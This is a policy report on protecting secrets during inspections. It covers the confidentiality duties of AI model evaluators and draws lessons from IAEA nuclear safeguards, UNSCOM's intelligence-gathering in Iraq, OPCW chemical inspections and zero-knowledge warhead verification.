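Developer A probably can't stop her from joining a competitor. California refuses to enforce most agreements that prevent people from working for a competitor, even those signed in another state. Under federal trade secret law, a court can forbid her to disclose A's secrets but can't stop her from taking the job. The court can put conditions on her new job only if there is evidence that she threatens to misuse the secrets, and knowing them is not enough.

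If she describes A's grading method to her new colleagues at B, A can sue both her and B. But she might only advise B to skip the three approaches that failed, which could save B months of work. Knowledge of failures can also be a trade secret, but A might never discover that she had used it. If it did, it would still have to prove that the knowledge was more than general expertise.

Her freedom to move depends largely on who employed her as a tester:

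| Her previous role | Could she join Developer B immediately? |
|---|---|
| Private evaluator in California | Usually yes |
| Employee of the American testing centre | Usually yes, though she may face limits on lobbying the government |
| Member of the EU's scientific panel | Yes, once she leaves the panel |
| Outside expert on a Commission evaluation | Yes, once the appointment ends |
| Official in the Commission's AI Office | She must report new jobs for two years, and the Commission can forbid one or attach conditions |
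| Employee of Britain's AISI | She may need approval for up to two years, and the government can ask her to wait |

She would have to keep A's secrets in every case, by law or by contract. But only the last two roles have rules that could delay her move, and the British rules are hard to enforce against someone who has already left.

The European Commission's 2026 regulation requires one group of outsiders to report job changes. If the Commission opens a case against a developer, that developer can hire outside lawyers and technical experts to read the confidential file. During the investigation and for three years afterwards, these lawyers and experts must tell the Commission if they go to work for the developer or one of its competitors. They must also confirm that they no longer have access to the confidential documents. The regulation does not require this of the Commission's own outside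 evaluators, who may have examined the model's weights.

There seems to be no good reason for this difference. Extending the duty to evaluators would be a small burden, because it wouldn't prevent anyone from taking a job. The duty would also be more useful if the Commission passed the news to Developer A, which could then check what the tester had seen and remind her and Developer B of her obligations.

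A long ban on working for rivals would make inspectors much harder to recruit. AISI has recruited staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the drafters of the European code's safety chapter want the AI Office to compete for the same people. Few of them would take a job testing models if it kept them out of the industry for two years afterwards. A short, paid cooling-off period, limited to people who have read a company's training records, would put off fewer of them.

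## How does the IAEA inspect sensitive plants without spreading their secrets?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected nuclear plants since the 1960s. Some contain machines from which a visitor could learn how to make material for a bomb. The agency's checks, known as safeguards, are meant to show that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The agency keeps secrets from spreading mainly by measuring the material and learning as little as possible about the machines. This is hardest at uranium enrichment plants, and governments argued for more than a decade about what inspectors could see there.

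### Measuring the material

The IAEA's duty to protect secrets is about as old as its inspections. In its 1968 rulebook, *The Agency's Safeguards System*, the agency promised to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". The same promise appears in INFCIRC/153, the 1972 template for agreements with countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons. Paragraph 8 lets the agency require "only the minimum amount of information and data" it needs for its work.

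The minimum can be quite small because the basic check is a kind of bookkeeping. Inspectors divide a plant into areas and calculate for each one:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + arrivals) − (departures + closing stock)

Paragraph 46 lets a country ask for a special area around a commercially sensitive step, so that inspectors measure what goes in and out. Suppose the area starts the year with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 5,000, ships 4,900 and has 1,095 left at the end. Five kilograms are unaccounted for, and the inspectors have to decide whether that is a measurement error or a theft. They can do this without knowing how the plant processed the uranium inside the area.

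Routine inspectors may visit only agreed "strategic points", which the IAEA describes as places through which it expects nuclear material to flow. INFCIRC/153 also caps the time they can spend. For a plant that enriches uranium to no more than 5 per cent, the yearly maximum is

100 + 0.4 × *E* inspector-days

where *E* is the plant's stock or yearly output, whichever is larger, in "effective kilograms". For uranium at this level, that means the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A plant that produces 190 tonnes a year at 4 per cent has an *E* of 190,000 × 0.04², or 304, counting only the product. The agency could spend up to about 222 inspector-days there, enough to keep one person on site for most of the working year.

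### What a country can refuse

A country can keep its most sensitive design documents on its own premises, where inspectors can read them and come back to check them. The agency doesn't get a copy. This protects the documents from a break-in at the agency's headquarters, though inspectors may still remember what they read.

The country can also have its officials accompany inspectors, as long as the officials don't delay or obstruct them. Inspectors may not operate the plant or give orders to its staff. If they want to see a particular operation, they have to ask the operator to carry it out.

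A country can also reject individual inspectors. INFCIRC/153 doesn't require it to give a reason, and the agency then has to propose someone else. A country could use this right to keep out an inspector from a rival's weapons laboratory, but it can also use it to remove inspectors who know how to catch it cheating. In September 2023, Iran barred about a third of the most experienced inspectors the agency had assigned to it. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, protested, but the rules formally allowed it. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the agency can refer them to its 35-member Board of Governors, but that process is slow.

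The rules give military secrets the most protection. Under paragraph 14, a country may take uranium out of safeguards for a military use other than weapons, such as fuel for a submarine's reactor. It has to tell the agency the amount and composition of the material. But the agency gets no "classified knowledge of the military activity" and can't inspect the material until it returns to peaceful use. Putting secrecy ahead of verification is hard to defend if the fuel is enriched enough for a bomb.

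### Managed access

After the 1991 Gulf War, the world learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at sites the agency had been inspecting. Measuring declared uranium couldn't reveal undeclared work in the next building. In 1997, the Board approved a model Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540, which gives inspectors access to many more places. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already inspecting the site. By the end of 2025, the protocol was in force in 144 countries.

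Wider access let inspectors see more secrets, so Article 7 provides for managed access. A country can ask for special arrangements to "prevent the dissemination of proliferation sensitive information", to protect commercial secrets, or to meet safety and physical security needs. These arrangements must not stop inspectors from doing the work needed to establish "the absence of undeclared nuclear materials and activities" at that location.

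The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) gives the example of a set route through a building. The route avoids areas unsafe for inspectors but still lets them see what the building is for. A company could use the same method to keep inspectors away from a workbench with a new component on it.

*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) describes how the negotiators disagreed about which secrets to protect. Germany proposed covering all classified information, but the Netherlands objected that a country could then classify anything it liked. Germany was mainly concerned about centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It argued that a 1950s agreement among four Western countries to keep centrifuge designs secret was among the most effective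 measures ever taken against the spread of nuclear weapons. The final text protects information that could help somebody build weapons, but does not use the word "classified".

Greece wanted the article to state that the agency decides which activities are necessary. The chairman replied that everyone already understood this, and left the words out. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the country decides what is sensitive and the agency decides what it still needs to do. That division is sensible, but inspectors can't force their way in, so if the country and the agency disagree, the agency can only report that it was unable to do its job.

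Managed access at least worked quickly in trials. The agency's staff told the negotiators that in 34 of 35 cases, inspectors who asked to see another part of a site got in within 15 minutes. But the countries had volunteered for the trials and presumably had little to hide.

### Secrecy inside the agency

Article 15 of the protocol requires the agency to maintain "a stringent regime" against the disclosure of secrets. The regime must include rules for handling information, conditions of employment, and procedures for breaches. The Board approves the regime and reviews it from time to time. The negotiators left the details out of the protocol so that the agency could update them.

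Iran described some of these details in a letter of complaint, which appears in the IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021* (2021). A country can ask the agency to classify a document as "safeguards confidential", and the agency can't lift that classification without the country's consent. Information about a country may go only to staff who need it for their work. Staff may not pass on what they learn or use it for private gain, even after they leave the agency. Departing employees must confirm that they aren't taking any confidential safeguards documents.

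The weak point is punishing people who break the rules. The agency can discipline or dismiss an employee, and its head can waive an official's legal immunity so that a national court can try the case. Neither helps much against a former inspector who has gone home to a country that doesn't want to prosecute. Brazil raised this problem during the negotiations. Germany proposed that every member country treat a breach by agency staff as a violation of its own secrecy laws, and South Korea suggested an independent commission to oversee the regime. The protocol includes neither idea. Germany's proposal would have done more to deter leaks by former inspectors, who have no agency job left to lose.

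### Why centrifuge plants are the hardest case

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the type that sustains a chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations need 3 to 5 per cent, and bombs typically use about 90 per cent. A gas centrifuge raises the proportion by spinning a uranium gas in a tall, thin cylinder called a rotor. The heavier uranium-238 moves towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the centre richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so operators pipe many together into a cascade. The same kind of centrifuge can make reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how the operator connects and runs the cascade.

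Small improvements to the design are worth a lot. In theory, the most a centrifuge can separate is proportional to

*L* × *v*⁴

where *L* is the length of the rotor and *v* is the speed of its wall. A rotor that spins 20 per cent faster could therefore do about twice as much work (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.1), if the material is strong enough to hold together. A competitor would most like to know what the rotor is made of and how its bearings work. An outer casing hides both, but somebody walking through a cascade hall could still estimate the size of the machines and see how the operator has connected them.

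The agency would have preferred to stay out of the cascade halls, but weighing the uranium going in and out isn't enough. The plant that makes 190 tonnes a year would use about 1,700 tonnes of natural uranium annually, containing roughly 12,000 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. That is about 0.2 per cent of the uranium-235 passing through the plant each year, so a small measurement error could hide it. An operator could also bring in unrecorded uranium, enrich it and remove it, and the books would still balance.

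### The Hexapartite Safeguards Project

The countries that had centrifuges took years to agree on a solution. The United States was pressing for tighter controls, and other governments suspected that it wanted to stop them from enriching uranium at all. Germany and Japan also disagreed with the Americans about whether inspectors should look for undeclared activities.

The Hexapartite Safeguards Project talks began in 1980 and produced an agreement in 1983. Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany took part, along with the IAEA and Euratom, which inspects nuclear material in Europe. The British, Dutch and West Germans jointly owned the enrichment company Urenco but couldn't agree among themselves. According to *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017), the Dutch government threatened to make its own deal with the inspectors for Urenco's plant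 at Almelo. By late 1981, the British and West Germans feared it would do so.

The solution was "limited-frequency unannounced access". Inspectors regularly check the areas where uranium enters and leaves the plant, and they visit the cascade halls without warning 4 to 12 times a year. The operator has to let them in within two hours of their request. That is enough time to cover a sensitive component, but far too little to switch a cascade from making bomb material back to making reactor fuel. Inside, escorted inspectors check the pipework for changes and use radiation detectors, but they do not take the machines apart.

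A rough calculation shows what the limit on visits costs. Producing a bomb's worth of 90 per cent uranium from natural uranium would take about 0.5 per cent of the example plant's yearly capacity. If the operator secretly used a twentieth of the machines, it would need about 40 days. Suppose that the altered pipes are visible throughout and inspectors make *n* visits on random days. The chance that at least one visit falls within those 40 days is

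1 − (1 − 40/365)ⁿ

This rises from 37 per cent with four visits to 75 per cent with twelve, but the extra visits also give inspectors more chances to learn about the machines.

Since the 1990s, the agency has also had a method that reveals little about a plant's design. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth and send it to a laboratory, which measures the enrichment of tiny uranium particles. The particles can remain long after an operator has put the pipes back. In 2003, samples from Iran contained highly enriched particles, many of which the agency later traced to second-hand equipment from Pakistan.

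Walker thinks that joint ownership of Urenco probably delayed the agreement but was worth it, because it made the technology harder for any one of the three countries to misuse. The agreement was a compromise between countries that already had centrifuges and were mostly allies, so they had much less to fear from each other than a country inspecting an enemy would.

### Brazil's screens at Resende

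Brazil tested the compromise in 2004, when it was preparing to open an enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. It put screens around the centrifuges, which its navy had developed, to hide them from inspectors. It said the machines contained valuable Brazilian inventions, particularly in their bearings.

Some foreign experts suspected that Brazil was hiding something else, such as parts or designs from abroad. Others worried that if Brazil could cover its centrifuges, Iran could ask to do the same, and inspectors had much stronger reasons to be suspicious there.

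Inspectors visited the plant in October, and the two sides reached an agreement in November. Brazil kept the machines covered but let inspectors see more of the pipes and valves leading to and from them, so inspectors could check how the machines were connected and follow the uranium through the plant. They could not study the rotors or bearings, but they didn't need to for these checks.

This was a good outcome because the inspectors mostly didn't need what a copier would have wanted. However, inspectors who can't see a centrifuge can't tell where its design came from. Brazil had not signed the Additional Protocol by the end of 2025, so the arrangement didn't rely on the protocol's Article 7, and the two sides had to work it out under Brazil's older safeguards agreement. A joint Brazilian-Argentine agency also inspects Resende, which gave the IAEA an independent body to work with.

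### The agency's record on leaks

There is no publicly confirmed case of an IAEA inspector passing a centrifuge design to another country or company. Rosenthal and colleagues wrote in 2010 that they knew of no case in which the agency had broken its duty to protect secrets, and Spain's delegate had said much the same in 1996. This is encouraging after decades of inspections, but a successful spy would have tried to avoid discovery. Rosenthal and colleagues also worked for or with an American government laboratory, and the US government, a strong supporter of safeguards, paid for their study.

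Leaks of the agency's reports are much better documented. The agency's head regularly reports to the Board on Iran, and journalists and think tanks often have copies before the Board meets. Iran complained about this in 2005, citing the danger of armed attacks on its nuclear sites. In its 2021 letter to the IAEA, it complained again and made 13 proposals. It said more than 1,000 people, including some who had left their diplomatic posts, had accounts on GovAtom, the website the agency uses to send reports to member countries.

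Iran objected to the leaks and also to the contents of the reports, which listed nuclear material down to the gram and described how Iran was building and running its plants. Iran argued that under its agreement the agency could publish only summaries, and only with Iran's consent. Its case is fairly strong on publication, because the agreement does require the consent of the countries concerned. It is weaker on what the Board may read, because the agreement lets the agency give the Board "specific information" as far as necessary, and the Board needs more than a summary to judge whether a country is cheating.

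The same letter asked the agency to investigate Olli Heinonen, its former head of safeguards, whom Iran accused of breaking confidentiality after he left. Heinonen joined American research institutes and often commented on Iran's programme. Such an expert can inform the public without revealing a secret, but outsiders can't easily tell which of his judgements rest on confidential information. Iran also wanted a confidentiality commission, like the one for chemical weapons inspections.

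In June 2025, Iranian state media made a much more serious accusation, that the agency had given Israel confidential information, including the names of nuclear scientists whom Israel later killed. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites that month, shortly after the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Iranian officials said Grossi's reporting had prepared the way for the attack, and Grossi replied that his report could hardly be a basis for military action. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July.

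There is no public proof that the agency passed the scientists' names to Israel. Israel has its own spies, and in 2018 it stole a large part of Iran's nuclear archive from a warehouse in Tehran. But Iran's earlier fear that detailed reports might help an attacker was reasonable, because a floor plan may help someone choose where to drop a bomb even if it doesn't explain how to enrich uranium.

Information has also leaked from the agency to a country it inspects. In May 2025, the agency reported "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents, which Grossi said had happened some years earlier. A country that knows what inspectors suspect can prepare its answers and remove evidence before they arrive, so the agency has to keep its own secrets from that country as well as protect the country's secrets.

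The agency's computers and phones are another weak point, because someone could steal secrets from them even if inspectors are careful. In 2012, hackers took contact details for more than 100 nuclear experts from an old server and posted them online. The agency said it did not believe the hackers had obtained safeguards information. In 2011, it looked into reports that somebody in Iran had tampered with inspectors' phones and laptops.

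### How A. Q. Khan got the designs

The most damaging known leak of centrifuge technology came from a contractor's employee. In 1972, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, an engineering laboratory that worked for the Dutch partner in Urenco. In 1974, he spent 16 days at Almelo, where he helped translate secret German documents about an advanced centrifuge. His employer later became suspicious and moved him to less sensitive work. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied designs and knowledge of the companies that supplied the parts.

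Khan then led Pakistan's enrichment programme, which produced material for nuclear weapons. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 1983, a Dutch court convicted him in his absence of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the conviction because he had not received a proper summons.

An inspector at Almelo would have struggled to do the same:

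| | Khan | An inspector under the Hexapartite rules |
|---|---|---|
| Time | More than three years at FDO, including 16 days at Almelo | 4 to 12 short visits to the cascade halls a year |
| Documents | Detailed centrifuge designs | Plant layout, capacity and uranium records |
| Contact with the technology | Worked on materials and components | Saw casings and pipes |
| Suppliers | Learned who made the parts | No need to know |
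| Supervision | Moved around fairly freely | Escorted by the operator |

The list of suppliers was particularly valuable. A drawing may specify a part that only a few factories can make, and Khan knew which ones to approach. An inspector who had memorised the shape of every casing in the hall would have left with far less useful information.

Company insiders also helped Iraq. In the late 1980s, former employees of a German company that had worked on Urenco's centrifuges sold Iraq designs and advice. One of them, Karl-Heinz Schaab, had learned about centrifuges by working on them, and a German court convicted him of treason in 1999.

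Inspectors had much less to steal than engineers did, so these cases don't show that inspectors are more honest. They do support the agency's approach of limiting what inspectors can learn as well as relying on their loyalty. The cases would be much less reassuring if inspectors had needed the same drawings as the engineers to do their job.

### Conclusions that outsiders can't check

The agency tells each country the results of its inspections and draws a yearly conclusion about it, but Rosenthal and colleagues note that its annual safeguards report doesn't give the public detailed results for individual countries. In the report for 2007, 82 countries had both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 47 of them. For the other 35, it concluded this only about the material they had declared, because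 it was still looking into whether they had anything else.

Outside experts can't repeat the calculation for a particular plant because the measurements are confidential. Critics of this secrecy have a good example in a fuel plant at Tokai, Japan. In 1994, an American non-profit group revealed that about 70 kilograms of plutonium had built up in the plant's equipment. The agency, which regards 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb, knew about the material and said that none had gone to a weapons programme. Japan later recovered most of it. The agency's explanation was probably right, but until the group's disclosure the public didn't know there was a problem to ask about.

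Member countries have also found the agency's judgements hard to follow. In 2013, several questioned its plan to give more weight to a country's overall circumstances when deciding how to inspect it. They feared that the agency might rely on secret intelligence or treat countries unequally. The agency explained itself more fully in its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). It marked the document "For official use only", though a blog on arms control law soon posted a copy. The document covered the agency's general methods, and there seems to be little reason to keep those secret from the people who are supposed to trust the results.

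The IAEA could publish more about how it reaches its conclusions and how large its measurement errors usually are, without naming a plant. It shouldn't publish everything about individual plants, because some of the data could help a competitor or an attacker. A second inspectorate can check confidential data, as Euratom does at Urenco's plants and the Brazilian-Argentine agency does at Resende. But each works for a group of countries that includes the one it is inspecting, so a suspicious government elsewhere may not find its agreement with the IAEA very convincing.

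## What do other arms inspections teach about spying and secrecy?

There is no public proof that an IAEA inspector ever passed on a centrifuge design, but in the 1990s a UN commission looking for banned weapons in Iraq also collected intelligence for governments, including the United States. The resulting scandal helped end the commission. Chemical weapons inspectors work under stricter rules and can use instruments that hide most of what they detect. Physicists have designed a way to recognise a nuclear warhead without recording anything secret about it.

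### Eavesdropping in Iraq

The UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission, or UNSCOM, in 1991, after the Gulf War. Its inspectors had to find Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles and supervise their destruction. Iraq hid many of them and lied about the rest. UNSCOM had no intelligence section, according to Time, so it asked governments for help. The United States lent it a U-2 spy plane. In 1995, a senior Iraqi defector revealed that the units hiding the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein. Anyone who eavesdropped on those units to find weapons would also learn how they protected him.

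A Washington Post story of January 1999, which Klevnas reposted in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, describes what happened next. Scott Ritter, an inspector and former US Marine, asked Israel for radio scanners, and UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, approved their use in 1996. Inspectors carried the scanners around Iraq and sent the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding. In March 1998, the United States took over the operation and installed automatic devices that relayed the signals to its National Security Agency. At UNSCOM, it let only the new chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy see the results. Israel had given UNSCOM full transcripts, but the United States gave it partial ones and kept the rest.

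American officials confirmed this operation. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that they described the extra intelligence as a by-product of the search for weapons. That description is fair for the first two years, when UNSCOM's chairman had approved the listening. It is less accurate after March 1998, because the United States then decided what UNSCOM could see.

In March 1999, the Post, citing unnamed American officials, reported that American technicians had hidden antennas in UNSCOM's equipment to intercept Iraqi military communications. The technicians had installed the equipment in 1996 to send pictures from UNSCOM's video cameras at Iraqi sites to its Baghdad office. Springer writes in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that the operation had nothing to do with banned weapons and that UNSCOM didn't know about it. Ekeus, Butler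 and the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, all denied knowing of it, and the White House refused to comment directly.

How the United States used the intelligence is less clear. Press reports claimed that it helped to choose targets for the American and British bombing of Iraq in December 1998. Officials told Time that the devices had recorded details of possible targets but had helped only moderately. Ritter claimed, according to CBS News in *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, that nine CIA officials were on an inspection team in Iraq during a coup attempt in June 1996 and might have organised it. He didn't offer proof of all his claims, and the White House denied using intelligence gathered for UNSCOM to change the regime.

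Ekeus said in his Yale-UN Oral History (2000) that he had deliberately made the listening multinational, with a country other than the United States in the lead. He said that a reported undercover operation inside UNSCOM, if it took place, was "stupid beyond belief". He later accused the United States of using inspections to look for Saddam and learn about Iraq's conventional forces, according to The Irish Times' *America ‘exploited’ UN Iraq arms inspectors*. But he was unclear about which incidents had happened while he was in charge.

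### What the spying cost UNSCOM

Iraq had already stopped the inspections in August 1998, and UNSCOM's staff had left before the bombing in December, so the revelations did not end the inspections. But they made it much harder for UNSCOM to return. *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, in Arms Control Today, said the revelations might have fatally undermined UNSCOM's credibility. In *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* (1999), diplomats told Crossette that the inspection system was now less likely to survive, and some feared for the UN's other disarmament work. Russia called for UNSCOM to be abolished, and Butler announced that he would not seek another term.

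In December 1999, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with another commission, UNMOVIC, whose inspectors didn't get into Iraq until November 2002. The delay was partly due to Iraq's objections to the sanctions and divisions within the Security Council. The U.S. spying also contributed, because it gave Iraq good evidence for what it had claimed for years, that the inspectors were spies.

### Why UNSCOM couldn't prevent it

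Most of UNSCOM's staff were on loan from governments. Ekeus told Arms Control Today, for *Shifting Priorities* (2000), that the Security Council had wanted to avoid creating a permanent bureaucracy. Each expert signed a contract to report only to Ekeus, but an expert on a short loan has a strong reason to keep the permanent employer happy. Butler said in an interview for Frontline's *Spying on Saddam* that weapons experts naturally came from defence and intelligence agencies, and that of course they would brief their governments when they went home.

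The dependence on equipment was harder to manage. UNSCOM needed American technicians to install its camera system, and an inspectorate without its own engineers is unlikely to find an antenna hidden in a transmitter. When Frontline asked Butler about piggybacking, he replied, "I can't know what I don't know." UNSCOM also needed governments to decode the recordings, so it couldn't tell whether the governments had left anything out. At one point, UNSCOM officials were so suspicious that the Americans invited them to the National Security Agency to look at the raw material.

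In March 1999, a panel reporting to the UN Security Council recommended that inspectors should be UN employees where possible and that the UN should buy its monitoring technology independently. It also wanted relations with intelligence agencies to be "one-way only" (quoted by the Acronym Institute), so that governments could give the inspectors information but would get none back. The Council adopted part of this in *UN Resolution 1284*, which made UNMOVIC's staff international civil servants.

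These were good reforms, but a government can still use one-way intelligence sharing to spy. If it wants to know what is inside a building, it can tell the inspectors that the building contains weapons, then read their report. An international AI inspectorate would also struggle to find staff without ties to a developer or a government.

### Chemical secrets

Iraq accepted UNSCOM because it had lost a war, but the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, needed the cooperation of governments and companies that had done nothing wrong. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit commercial factories because many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both mustard gas and some inks.

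The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* lets inspectors ask only for the information they need, as nuclear safeguards do. Inspectors may not record information they come across by accident if it is irrelevant to compliance. Photographs and plans needed only for inspecting one factory can be kept locked up there. The OPCW must also notify a country at least 30 days before clearing an employee to see that country's confidential information.

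The remedies for a leak are weaker. The OPCW accepts no liability for a breach by its staff, although its head can discipline them and, in serious cases, waive their immunity. The duty of secrecy has no end date, but the secrecy agreement that each employee signs expires five years after they leave. Five years is short for a manufacturing process that a company may use for decades, but it would be ample for most AI training recipes.

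Challenge inspections, in which one member country demands a look at any site in another, are the hardest to reconcile with secrecy. The host can't refuse the inspection, but it can manage the inspectors' access. It may remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also ask the inspectors to choose a sample of buildings. If one of 20 buildings contains a weapon and the inspectors choose five, they have only a 25 per cent chance of picking it, but the host can't know in advance which five to clean up. Where the host refuses full access, it has to make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it isn't hiding a violation.

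A country that demands a challenge inspection can send an observer, but the host may refuse to admit them. This right to refuse is a sensible precaution after UNSCOM, because the observer works for the accuser. No country has yet demanded such an inspection, so the evidence that these arrangements work comes from practice runs.

### An instrument that reports only listed chemicals

A chemical sample can reveal much more than whether a factory makes weapons. OPCW inspectors can analyse one with a gas chromatograph-mass spectrometer, which separates a mixture into its component chemicals, breaks their molecules into charged fragments and measures the fragments' masses. Software then compares each chemical's characteristic pattern with a library of known patterns. An ordinary laboratory would list every chemical it recognised, and a competitor might learn from the list which solvent or additive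 the factory used.

The OPCW's software therefore has a "blinded" mode that reports only chemicals relevant to the convention. If a sample contains 40 chemicals and none is in the OPCW's library, the inspector learns only that there was no match. The machine has still measured the patterns of all 40 chemicals, so the factory has to trust that nobody can recover them later.

Blinded instruments report only chemicals on an agreed list, so they miss any dangerous chemical the list omits. The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists didn't include the Novichok nerve agents when somebody used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018, and its members added them the following year. An AI test that reported only on an agreed list of dangerous abilities would have the same problem, probably more often, because new abilities appear more often than new nerve agents.

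The OPCW's best-known leaks spread no weapons technology. In 2019, internal documents appeared online about a dispute over the organisation's findings on a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria. The OPCW concluded that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality. As with the leaked IAEA reports on Iran, political interest in a conclusion was a stronger motive for leaking than the value of an industrial secret.

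Some governments still don't fully trust the system. The American law implementing the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. If every government claimed the same exceptions, challenge inspections would be of little use.

### The failure of the biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. From 1995 to 2001, governments negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and factories, and investigations of suspected violations. Many drug and biotechnology companies, especially American ones, feared that inspections would expose their secrets. Unlike a chemical sample, a swab with a few living cells might let a competitor grow the microbe that a company uses to make a drug. In this way, a production strain is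 rather like a file of model weights.

The negotiators took these fears seriously. The draft that Pearson and Sims analysed in *Article IV* (2000) was stricter in some ways than the chemical rules. Employees would have had to promise secrecy for life, and the new organisation would have kept a record of each access to confidential information for ten years. A government could have blocked an employee's clearance to see its secrets by objecting within 30 days. By early 2000, only four passages in the main article on confidentiality were still disputed. Pearson and Sims saw clear political will to finish the protocol before the end of 2001.

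In July 2001, the United States rejected the draft inspection protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that the protocol would put company secrets and national security at risk without doing much to catch cheats. American officials also worried that it would expose research on defences against biological weapons and weaken export controls, which other countries wanted it to loosen. The Bush administration was sceptical of several other arms control agreements too.

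Industry's fears strengthened the American case against the protocol, but they probably didn't decide the matter alone. European governments also had large drug companies to protect, yet they were ready to accept it. The doubt about catching cheats was harder to answer, because a small, innocent-looking laboratory can make a dangerous quantity of a germ and quickly destroy the evidence. More confidentiality would have reassured companies but made cheating even harder to catch.

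### Information barriers for warheads

Past nuclear arms treaties mainly counted missiles and bombers, which are easy to see. To verify a limit on warheads, an inspector has to confirm that the object in a container is a real warhead, not a dummy. The radiation that would confirm this also reveals secrets about the warhead's materials and design. If the inspector's country has no nuclear weapons, those secrets could help it build one, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the host to give such help.

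An information barrier is a partial solution. A detector measures the radiation, and a computer in a sealed box compares the data with agreed limits. The inspector sees only a green or red light.

The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on this approach from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative, which aimed to put surplus weapons material under international monitoring without revealing its secret properties. The system would have confirmed that a container held plutonium of the right type, above a minimum mass. The three sides developed the technology but never put the arrangement into force. Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that such limits let the host know exactly how far it can cheat. If the minimum were 2 kilograms, a host could remove 1.9 kilograms from a 4-kilogram object and still pass.

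Britain and Norway began to test similar ideas in 2007. In a 2009 exercise, Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played a nuclear power dismantling a warhead, and Britain, which does, played the inspector. Radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. The two countries also designed an information barrier together, so that each could understand how it worked. But they were friendly governments handling a fake weapon, and a rival would have had much more reason to suspect the equipment.

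### A measurement that cancels out the secret

*A Zero Knowledge Protocol For Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a method that never records the secret. It compares a warhead with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps one the inspector has picked from a missile in service.

The host shines a beam of neutrons through each object onto a row of detectors. The detectors are tubes of gel full of tiny droplets, and a neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a bubble. Suppose each detector would collect 100 bubbles with nothing in the way. The reference warhead blocks some neutrons, so three detectors behind it would collect 40, 70 and 55. Those numbers are secret because they show where the warhead is thick or dense.

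1. Before the inspection, the host works out how far each number falls short of 100. It then secretly exposes the detectors to neutrons until they contain 60, 30 and 45 bubbles.
2. It prepares a second set of detectors in the same way and presents both sets to the inspector, with the bubbles hidden.
3. The inspector chooses at random which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the warhead under test.
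4. The host exposes both objects to the same agreed quantity of neutrons, which both sides measure.
5. The two sides count the bubbles together.

| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret preload | 60 | 30 | 45 |
| Added behind a genuine warhead | 40 | 70 | 55 |
| **Total the inspector sees** | **100** | **100** | **100** |
| Added behind a fake with material missing | 40 | 85 | 55 |
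| **Total the inspector sees** | **100** | **115** | **100** |

If the warhead is genuine, the inspector sees 100 everywhere. They could have predicted that result before the test, so they learn nothing about the design.

The host might try to cheat by preparing one set of detectors with 60, 15 and 45 bubbles, so that the fake produces a total of 100 everywhere. But if the inspector uses that set on the reference warhead, the second detector will show 85 instead of 100. If the host doctors both sets, the reference warhead is certain to give a wrong total. The host's best chance of escaping detection is therefore one in two per round, or one in 32 over five rounds. Slides by Glaser (2015) give the inspector's confidence as 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five.

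Real counts vary by chance. A detector that averages 100 bubbles will often be off by about 10, the square root of 100, so a single count of 115 wouldn't prove much. The host and inspector would need longer exposures or repeated tests.

The variation in the counts could also reveal the secret. For random counts like these, the variance, a measure of spread, equals the average. In the first detector, the preload has a variance of 60 and the warhead adds 40. In the second, the preload has a variance of 30 and the warhead adds 70, so the total variance is 100 in both. If the host could put in exactly 60 and 30 bubbles every time, the averages would still be 100, but the variances would be 40 and 70. After enough tests, the inspector could work out the secret numbers from the variances.

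### Tests with metal cubes

In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tried the method on patterns of steel and aluminium cubes under a cover. They used seven detectors and about 1,200 bubbles per detector in total over ten exposures. A matching pattern gave a flat result. They easily detected patterns with left and right swapped, a steel cube added or a steel cube missing. Replacing a steel cube with an aluminium one was harder to spot, and chance alone would produce such a result with a probability of 1.3 per cent.

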